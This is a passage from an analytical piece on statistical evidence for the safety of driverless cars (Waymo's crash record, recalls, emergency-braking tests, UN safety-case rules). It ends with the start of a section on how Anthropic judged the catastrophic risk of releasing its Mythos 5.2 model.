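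The second row is much higher because a count varies by roughly its own square root, so estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which is (1.96 ÷ 0.2)². With the 11 billion miles in the last row, a car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of being shown to be better. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%. A car that is only 5% better would need 215 billion miles for an 80% chance.

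Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, now adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles and 55 years to drive 11 billion.

The death rate for human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. If a company spent decades proving that its car was safer than human drivers were in 2013, the human rate might have fallen to match the car's by the time it finished.

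### Counting less severe crashes

Companies prefer to count injuries because, as the table shows, demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries and 11 billion for deaths. Waymo has already driven more than 161 million miles.

Applying the result to deaths assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as likely to be deadly as those of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply about 71 reported injuries for every death. If a driverless car had 82% fewer injuries but each was 5.6 times as likely to be fatal, it would kill about as many people as human drivers do. This could happen if the car avoided nearly every low-speed collision but occasionally drove at full speed into a place where people were working. A company can check for this pattern by measuring whether its cars' advantage over human drivers shrinks as crashes become more severe.

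Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software during testing, happen far more often than crashes. But Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against basing safety decisions on the trend in disengagements. A fall may mean that the car has improved, or only that the test drivers trust it more.

### Giving credit for engineering evidence

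A company usually has reasons to trust a car before it drives on public roads. These may include simulations, design reviews and a simple backup system that can stop the car. Zhao and colleagues propose using conservative Bayesian inference to take such evidence into account.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete curve of beliefs, like the Beta curves for the Ringhals inspections. When a car has had few or no fatal crashes, the answer depends heavily on the shape of that curve, which is hard to justify in detail. The conservative method needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver. It then uses whichever curve consistent with that belief is least favourable to the car.

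For a clean record, the least favourable curve has only two points. It puts the 90% on a car exactly 100 times as safe as a human driver and the remaining 10% on a car only just more deadly than a human driver. Among cars that are too dangerous, the second car is the hardest to identify by driving because it kills least often.

The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1. To be 95% confident, an assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, so the driving record has to multiply the odds by 2.1. The safe car would have a 99% chance of no deaths over 69 million miles, and the dangerous one a 47% chance. Dividing 99 by 47 gives 2.1, so 69 million miles without a death are enough.

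That is a quarter of the RAND figure. But if the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9, and the record has to multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles, which is more than the RAND figure.

The method is otherwise conservative, but it accepts as given the 90% confidence that the car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. A car exactly as deadly as a human driver would have almost a 50% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, compared with a 5% chance for 275 million. It is hard to see how simulations of a neural network could justify that 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues more plausibly suggest relying on backup systems simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

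The saving also disappears after a single death. The conservative method then requires 3.9 billion miles to show that the death rate is below 0.41 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior.

### Two sensing systems in one car

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed dividing a car's perception into two systems. One uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each should be able to guide the car alone, so the car overlooks an object only if both systems miss it.

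Suppose each system misses 1 object in 10,000. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same object is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million.

By the rule of three, showing directly that the shared miss rate is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million objects without a shared miss. Showing that each system's own miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes only about 30,000 objects per system without a miss.

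But the two systems may fail for the same reason. Heavy spray can blind cameras and weaken lidar, and a child behind a parked van is hidden from both. If the second system also misses 1% of the objects that the first one misses, the chance becomes

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 million,

which is 100 times as high. A 1% overlap would be easy to overlook. To rule out anything larger, testers would have to collect about 300 misses by one system and find that the other had caught every one. At 1 miss per 10,000 objects, that takes about 3 million objects. To show that the overlap is as small as independence implies, they would need about 30,000 misses and therefore 300 million objects, as many as for testing both systems together. Most of the saving therefore comes from assuming independence, which engineers have to defend with physics and with tests in fog, glare and other conditions likely to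 affect both systems.

The car's own records can't reveal the overlap either, because neither system records an object that both have missed. Testers need another way to know which objects were there, such as placing the objects themselves on a test track.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also argues that driverless cars need several types of sensor, not just cameras. Different sensors can protect a car even if one network combines their signals, but the carmaker then can't test two halves of the system separately and multiply their miss rates.

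### What Waymo's 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo.

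With 185 crashes, chance matters little. If the human figure is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 84%. The choice of which human drivers to compare against matters more. For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. For human drivers, it combines police crash reports with estimates of miles driven in the areas where it operates. It limits the human data to passenger vehicles, gives more weight to the places where its own cars drive most, and adds an allowance for injuries not reported to the police.

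That allowance is reasonable but uncertain. A company has to report minor crashes that two private drivers might settle between themselves, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries go unreported. If Waymo had increased the human figure by that much, removing the increase would still leave a 76% reduction.

In *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Loupia (2026) advises some caution about the method. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also favors Waymo. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Still, only a very large error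 in the human figures would erase an advantage of this size.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles that RAND requires. At least two people had died in such crashes by the end of 2025. In both crashes another vehicle ran into the Waymo, but the human rate includes such deaths too. If there were no other deaths through June 2026, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, twice the national rate.

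The national rate is also a poor comparison for robotaxis because it includes motorcycles and fast rural roads. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) provides better evidence. If Waymo's advantage grows as crashes become more severe, its cars are probably not avoiding minor crashes in ways that cause more deadly ones.

### New software and new roads

Waymo drove the 271 million miles with many versions of its software, and it moved into new cities along the way. Under the rules for reactor inspections, each new version would need its own qualification.

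Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this problem. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim in the earlier example. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, the old version's whole record counts for it, and it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed, partly because the 90% starting confidence applied only to the old version.

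At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would drive 19 million miles in about five weeks and 170 million in about ten months. If it released major updates more often than every ten months, each version would be replaced before it had driven enough miles for an assessor with 80% confidence. The same numbers apply to a move from one city to another.

Injury crashes allow a much faster check. At Waymo's average rate, its cars would have about 34 of them in 50 million miles, while human drivers would have about 189. After one quarter, the company could say with 95% confidence that a new version had 75% to 88% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That is precise enough to detect a version that had become much worse overall. El Español reports that Waymo's advantage has held up as the fleet has grown, and that the company now has to show the same in new places.

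A check like this would still miss a fault that appears only in rare situations. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 cases (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo says that nobody was hurt. If all 11 cases had injured somebody, Waymo's total would have risen from about 185 crashes to 196, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

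Eleven such entries without an injury are weak evidence that these entries are harmless. At 95% confidence, they rule out only injury rates above 24% per entry.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending a stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around one, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026). The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its record, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

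Most of the later evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district's buses have cameras to record drivers who pass them illegally. The cameras also recorded Waymo's cars doing so. None of the Austin incidents involved a collision, so they would not have appeared in crash statistics. Cities without such cameras may have had incidents that nobody recorded.

Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin and asked whether it had fixed the software and planned a recall. Waymo had identified a fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. It finished updating the cars' software on 17 November, so the recall of 3,067 vehicles it filed on 10 December put the fix on record without changing the cars further.

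Waymo considered the updated cars better than human drivers in this situation and refused the district's request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December it tested its cars with the district's buses and collected data on the buses' light patterns. But the violations continued, and by 20 January 2026 the district had confirmed 24, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

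The best-documented case happened on the morning of 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

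The car would have passed a test of school bus detection here, because it detected the bus, registered that its signals might be on, and stopped. The assistant then made a perception error, and the car made a decision error by accepting the assistant's answer even though the arms were still out. The fault behind the earlier incidents is harder to classify. A car that stops and then leaves too early may have stopped detecting the lights, or it may have detected them and applied the wrong rule. Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests that it considered the lights at least part of the problem.

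Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus that morning, so Waymo's claim to outperform people may well be true. But a software fault, unlike one driver's carelessness, is present in every car that runs the software. A company can also correct the fault in thousands of cars at once, so it makes sense for regulators to expect more than a better average safety record.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. It found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny points out that the public version of the filing hides the total and that an inquiry is not a finding of fault.

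Most of the incidents happened after the update, which shows that it left a serious problem. Koopman reached the same conclusion months earlier in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The update may still have helped, since the fleet was growing and the later period was longer.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Austin had recorded about one violation per school week, and at that rate three school weeks would pass without one only 5% of the time. If the district's cameras were still running and every violation led to a citation, a clean record since March would be strong evidence that something Waymo did later had worked, at least in Austin. It would be little evidence of how the cars behave around buses with different lights in cities without cameras.

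### Closed freeway lanes

On 18 May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. California's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused its freeway rides. In June the company recalled more than 3,800 cars for a software update after its cars had entered such zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026).

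Freeway rides later resumed. In November three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. That same week, another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. The DMV banned the company's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson saying that the new incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

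So the June update did not solve the problem. It may have reduced it, but nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly, so a failure rate is impossible to calculate. The three cars at Burlingame also count as closer to one test than three, because they faced the same signs and cones.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 19 November it filed two recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recall for closed lanes had no final fix by 28 November, so keeping the cars off freeways was still the only protection.

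The other recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car was in a collision. Waymo completed that update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. It is too early to judge whether the update worked.

The 82% figure shows little about freeways, because it is an average over all of Waymo's driving and most of its operating areas had no freeway service. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, the ban may lead to more deaths, since passengers who switch to ordinary taxis would face a higher risk. But the DMV left the cars on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is much stronger.

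### Testing what the car sees and what it does

The remedy for these failures depends on whether the car overlooked something or misjudged what it saw. Better sensors may help a car that did not see the cones, but not one that saw them and concluded that the lane was open. The car at the traffic break probably saw the patrol cars, since it seemed to be trying to get around them. The officer case falls between the two, because the car lost sight of a person whom a human driver would have remembered.

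The published accounts do not establish whether faulty perception or faulty decisions sent the cars into the closed lanes. Waymo could find out by replaying each incident in simulation with every cone, sign and worker correctly marked. If the car still enters the lane, the fault is in its decisions; otherwise, it is in its perception. This is a mechanistic check similar to editing a chest X-ray, and it could show whether a fix addresses the actual cause before the cars encounter another closure.

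The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. But KQED reports that the ban covers testing as well as ordinary operation, so Waymo will need evidence from other states, test tracks or simulation to show how often the repaired car fails. If its cars handled 299 different closures without entering one, that would rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, provided that the closures resembled those on California's freeways. If the fleet met 1,000 closures a month, though, a 1% failure rate would send about ten cars a month into places where people are working. To rule out a rate of more than one entry a month with the same confidence, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a failure.

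## Approving a car by fixed tests or by a safety case

Waymo did not have to show a federal regulator how well its cars could see or drive before they carried passengers, because the United States has no national performance standard for driverless systems. A regulator that wants this evidence in advance can set tests that every car must pass, as NHTSA has done for automatic emergency braking. It can also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In June 2026 a United Nations forum chose safety cases for driverless cars.

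Under either approach, the regulator has to account for scenes that are rare, dangerous and hard to see, such as a child stepping out from between parked cars at night in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h.

### The emergency braking tests

NHTSA's rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), applies to new cars and light trucks, nearly all of which have a human driver. If the car is about to hit a vehicle or a pedestrian, it must warn the driver and then brake by itself. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year.

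The legal text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, lists eight combinations of conditions for tests with a dummy vehicle ahead, all in daylight. The dummy is stopped, moving slowly or braking. The test car approaches at up to 80 km/h, or at up to 100 km/h in some tests where the driver also brakes. The pedestrian tests use mannequins:

| Pedestrian | Car's speed | Lighting |
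|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right, to the middle of the car's path | 10–60 km/h | Daylight, low beams, high beams |
| Adult crossing from the right, to the near side of the car's path | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the car's path, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Daylight, low beams, high beams |
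| Adult walking ahead of the car | 10–65 km/h | Daylight, low beams, high beams |

There are 12 pedestrian tests, counting each kind of lighting separately. In the dark tests, the surrounding light can be at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. All the tests take place on a dry track, with clean sensors and no rain or fog.

To pass, the car must not touch the mannequin or the dummy vehicle. It must also not brake needlessly when it drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate and between two parked vehicles.

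The standard does not set a number of runs. NHTSA can choose any speed within the range for each run, and one contact is enough to fail. Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the no-contact rule, among other things. The agency clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian test and denied most of the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

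### What the runs could show

If a car completes every run without a contact, the formula from the 29-crack test gives the contact rates that the result rules out, with 95% confidence:

| Clean runs of each pedestrian test | Total runs | Average contact rate ruled out | Contact rate ruled out for any one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Above 22% | Above 95% |
| 5 | 60 | Above 4.9% | Above 45% |
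| 29 | 348 | Above 0.9% | Above 9.8% |

One clean run of the hidden-child test therefore gives almost no information about how often the car would hit the mannequin. Even 29 clean runs would only meet NASA's standard for crack detection.

The rule is much harder on the carmaker than it appears from these numbers. To have a 95% chance of passing one run in each of the 20 vehicle and pedestrian conditions, a car can make contact in no more than about 1 run in 390. The carmaker would need about 1,170 runs of its own without contact to show that the rate is that low, and it does not know how many runs NHTSA will do. So a strict pass rule can lead carmakers to build a very reliable system even if the regulator collects little evidence itself.

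A more lenient rule would weaken that pressure. If a car could touch the mannequin in two of seven runs and still pass, a car with a 20% chance of contact on each run would pass 85% of the time. Under the no-contact rule, it would pass only 21% of the time.

These figures describe encounters with a mannequin on a test track. Repeated runs show whether the car reacts consistently, but a real child may wear a dark coat, crouch or run diagonally. NHTSA cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. Many of those systems were probably weaker than the new standard requires, but the estimate is still a reason not to assume that a car with a good track score will avoid nearly every pedestrian.

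### Why fixed tests are useful, and how to tune a car to them

US law requires vehicle safety standards to be practicable and objective. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA needs a test it can repeat if it doubts a certificate. If the standard specifies the mannequin, speed and light level, two laboratories can run the same test and should get similar results. If the car hits the mannequin, the carmaker cannot excuse the collision by arguing that the overall risk is reasonable.

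The same precision lets a developer train a network on the official mannequins, parked cars and crossing angle. The network could then learn a shortcut, such as relying on the way the mannequin's legs move. NHTSA's freedom to choose the speed makes it harder to tune the system to a few exact runs, and the standard separately requires the system to brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 73 km/h. But a tester would have to change the mannequin's clothing, posture or movement to find out whether the network had learned to recognise the mannequin instead of people.

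A developer can also make the system brake on weaker evidence. This would help it avoid the mannequin but might cause more false alarms on the road, where sudden braking can lead to a rear-end crash. The false-alarm tests cover only two harmless situations, each with and without the driver braking. Even for those situations, four runs without a false alarm would rule out only false-alarm rates above 53%.

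Carmakers currently have to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests on 2025 models showed that systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. An industry group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

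The poor results could be a reason to give carmakers more time or to keep up the pressure. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The fixed tests have at least shown that the cars do not yet meet the requirement reliably, and the argument is about when they should have to.

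### The hidden child after dark

About 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. FMVSS 127 tests cars with an adult in plain view in the dark and with a hidden child in daylight, but not with a hidden child in the dark. Passing both tests does not show that a car can handle the combination.

The measurements in the standard show why. The parked cars can be as close as 2.2 m to the centre of the test car's path. The child mannequin walks at 5 km/h, so it takes about 1.6 seconds to get from the edge of the parked cars to the centre of the path. At 50 km/h, the test car travels 22 m in that time. If it can slow by 9 metres per second every second, it needs 10.7 m to stop, which leaves about 0.8 seconds to recognise the child and apply the brakes.

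Suppose a system needs 0.5 seconds in daylight and 0.9 seconds in the dark. It stops in time for the hidden child in daylight. It also passes the tests with an adult in the dark, where 0.9 seconds is fast enough because nothing hides the adult during the approach. But when the child steps out at night, the system brakes too late and hits the child at about 17 km/h.

NHTSA should probably add this test to the standard, given how many pedestrians die in the dark. A developer could then tune the system to handle a hidden child at night, but the system might still fail if it was also raining. Ten features of a scene with three variations each give 59,049 combinations, and testing each one 29 times would take about 1.7 million runs.

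### What the UN rules require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on vehicle rules, approved two parallel sets of rules on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also be used by countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. The US delegation supported No. 26, but Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) points out that it will have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA writes its own rule.

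Regulation 185 is not yet in force either. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* estimated that entry into force would take about a month.

Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to have a safety management system. The company must assign responsibility for safety, look for hazards and act on what it finds, from the start of development until the cars are no longer in use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, describes regular independent audits by people inside and outside the company. These audits can reveal, for instance, that nobody investigates near misses, but a well-run company can still build a car that fails to detect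 a child.

The safety case has to cover the car itself. The manufacturer first describes the conditions in which the system will operate, such as road types, speeds, weather and light. It then has to show that the car is free from unreasonable risk in those conditions. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the benchmark is the performance of a "competent and careful human driver".

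A manufacturer might claim that its car can stop in time for the hidden child whenever a competent and careful driver could. To support this, it would have to show that the car slows down beside parked cars, recognises a partly visible child quickly enough at night and brakes hard enough. Track tests could measure braking and recognition time, and drives on real roads could show whether the car slows down beside parked cars.

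This lets the manufacturer get credit for careful driving, which the emergency braking tests don't measure because the tester sets the speed. A driverless car can make up for slower recognition by driving more slowly where somebody might be hidden. At 30 km/h the car would have about 1.1 seconds to recognise the child and start braking, so even the system that needs 0.9 seconds would stop in time.

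The approval authority judges whether the evidence supports the claims. Sidley reports that the authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. For a blind trial like the one at Ringhals, it could stage the night scene with a mannequin and parked cars that the developer had never seen.

### When to believe a simulation

Manufacturers can simulate thousands of versions of the scene, varying the child's height, the coat, the headlights and the gap between the parked cars, without endangering anyone. The UN rules require them to show that the simulation is credible and that they understand its limits. The obvious check is to predict the results of some of the scenes with the simulator, then stage those scenes on a track and compare.

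A simulator could reproduce the braking distance perfectly and still fail this check. If it makes a child in dark clothes slightly too easy to see, the simulated car may recognise the child in 0.5 seconds when the real car needs 0.9 seconds. The comparison should cover when the system recognises the child as well as whether the car stops.

Large numbers of simulated runs can look more convincing than they are. Suppose the simulated car avoids the child in all 10,000 versions. With 95% confidence, this rules out a failure rate above 0.03% in the simulator. But the simulator may sometimes show a safe stop where the real car would hit the child. To show with the same confidence that this happens in at most 1% of scenes, the manufacturer would need 299 physical runs, chosen at random from the same scenes, with no such error. Those 299 runs would rule out a real failure rate above 1% even without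 the simulator.

Simulation is more useful if the manufacturer uses it to find the hardest versions of a scene and then stages those on a track. As with the worst-case flaws in reactor inspections, the developer also has to check that scenes that look easy to people are easy for the network.

### Numbers in the rules and numbers left open

The co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules depend more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The rules do contain some technical numbers. A May 2026 proposal to amend the global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), included a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared for some situations where the system must fall back to a lower-risk state. It also called for recording images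 from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The working party adopted a revised version of the proposal.

The rules set no such number for the risk of hitting a pedestrian. They require that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" and that the system detect and respond to relevant objects. Sidley notes that they set no quantitative performance requirements. The manufacturer therefore has to propose how often the car may overlook a child, how many tests would show this and how closely the simulator must match reality. The authority has to decide whether to accept the proposal.

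Even the human benchmark is open to disagreement, because an authority has to decide what a careful driver would do and whether that driver could have avoided the collision. If a careful driver would slow to 40 km/h beside the parked cars and the system did the same, the system that needs 0.9 seconds would stop with less than a tenth of a second to spare. If a careful driver would drive at 50 km/h and the system did too, it would hit the child.

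### Unknown scenes and training data

ISO 21448 is one of two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that can help a manufacturer prepare its case. It covers harm that happens when nothing in the car has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but the software does not recognise a child. Engineers sort scenes by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the risk from known hazardous scenes by changing the design or restricting where the car can drive. They also search for unknown hazardous scenes through analysis, simulation and driving, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer has to choose the criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard does not set one level for all cars.

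Engineers can estimate how often a car will meet kinds of scene that nobody has thought of. A simple method is to divide the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the total number of scenes recorded. If 10,000 encounters with pedestrians include 40 kinds that appeared only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 0.4%. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide scenes into kinds, and most new scenes may be harmless. But an assessor can still check it, along with the bound on new kinds of failure that Li, Hays and colleagues developed for AI agents.

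ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test it. Developers have to work out from the safety requirements what the data should contain, check for gaps and wrong labels, and keep test data separate from training data. For the hidden child, they might find that a collection of 100,000 pedestrian images contains only a dozen partly hidden children at night, which would be a good reason to collect more such images before running any tests.

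### Reporting after approval

The manufacturer has to keep monitoring its cars after approval. Under the UN rules it must investigate and report critical and significant occurrences, and use what it learns to update its safety case. The cars must also store safety-related data that investigators can retrieve.

If a car hit the hidden child, the images from the seconds before the collision could show when the child became visible and how long the system took to react. A near miss is harder to find. If the child jumped back and the system never recognised anybody, the event might not trigger the car to store the images or send a report. A manufacturer could look for such cases by running a slower, more accurate model over a random sample of recordings. Like auditing negative results at a hospital, this will find few misses, and for the same reason.

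In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet and more consistent rules for audits, according to a list of documents on GlobalAutoRegs. Waymo's repeated recalls show why a reporting duty needs such a plan, since knowing about a fault does not protect anyone while the cars keep driving with it.

### The list or the assessor

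The best argument for the safety case is that roads are too varied for any list of tests. Delegates met this problem while drafting the UN rules, which include a table of how pedestrians, cyclists and animals may behave. When a campaign group asked them to count animals as road users, some wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Unlike a fixed test, which can require a car to brake for a particular child, a safety case can require the manufacturer to explain what the car will do when it can't reliably identify what its sensors detect.

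Critics can reply that this puts a lot of trust in the assessor. The company seeking approval writes the case, chooses most of the evidence and knows its software far better than the authority does. Suppose it presents 29 clean runs of the night scene. One assessor might accept this result, which rules out failure rates above 10%, while another might demand 299 runs. Without a threshold in the rules, it would be hard for the company to prove that the second assessor was unreasonable, or for the public to prove that the first was careless.

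Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because countries that apply Regulation 185 will generally accept each other's approvals. A manufacturer that can choose where to apply has a reason to choose an authority that requires less. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that, during the drafting, the British representative explained that the competence requirements apply to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that receive it. The receiving countries therefore depend on the skill and independence of another country's assessor.

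Guidance with worked examples could make assessors' judgments more consistent. Drafters prepared such a document for the forum's November 2026 session, but they were still working on what counts as suitable evidence for a safety case. China has added more detailed requirements of its own, and its mandatory standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. NHTSA plans to ask the public how to assess driverless cars and expects to develop objective, repeatable tests.

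For driverless cars, the safety case seems the better starting point, because no amount of testing would make a fixed list of tests complete, while an authority can add numbers to a safety case. The authority could require the manufacturer to state, before seeing the test results, the highest failure rate it considers acceptable for each dangerous scene. The authority could then choose some test scenes itself and publish how many runs the car completed and how many it failed.

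Repeated testing would be fairly practical for the hidden-child test because a mannequin can cross a track again and again, whereas a crack can take weeks to grow and a patient with a rare disease may take months to find. If each run took ten minutes, 299 runs would take about 50 hours. The authority should vary the coat, the parked cars, the lighting and the child's path between runs so that they don't all repeat the same scene.

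## Deciding whether Claude Mythos 5.2 was safe to release

A carmaker knows that its car must not hit a child, but the developer of a general AI model has to guard against disasters that have never happened, in tasks that its users have not yet invented. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released one such model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is the same model with looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations have to apply to use it.

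Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour as "low". The company wrote the policy that sets its risk thresholds, and it judges for itself whether a model has crossed one.

### Weapons, AI research and misalignment

The policy covers models that help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that speed up AI research so much that far more powerful models arrive very quickly. It also covers models that act in ways their developer did not intend (misalignment) in high-stakes settings.

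Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, describes two thresholds for weapons. (A system card is the account of a model's tests that a company publishes with the model.) A model crosses the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold.

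Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used the model on two research scenarios (results quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging how new its ideas were.

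Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly reviews these documents, agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. Without that score, outsiders cannot tell how close Mythos 5.2 came to it. The researchers who tested IDx-DR, by contrast, fixed their passing score before they saw any results.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic on AI research, where the company decided that the model had not crossed the threshold either. One sign the company looks for is AI causing a lasting doubling in the pace of development, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that its internal measures did not show one. In early November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A NASA engineer would plan for the worse end of that range, and by that standard the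 estimate does not rule out a doubling. It does not establish one either, so the decision depends on whether the burden is to prove that a doubling has happened or that it has not.

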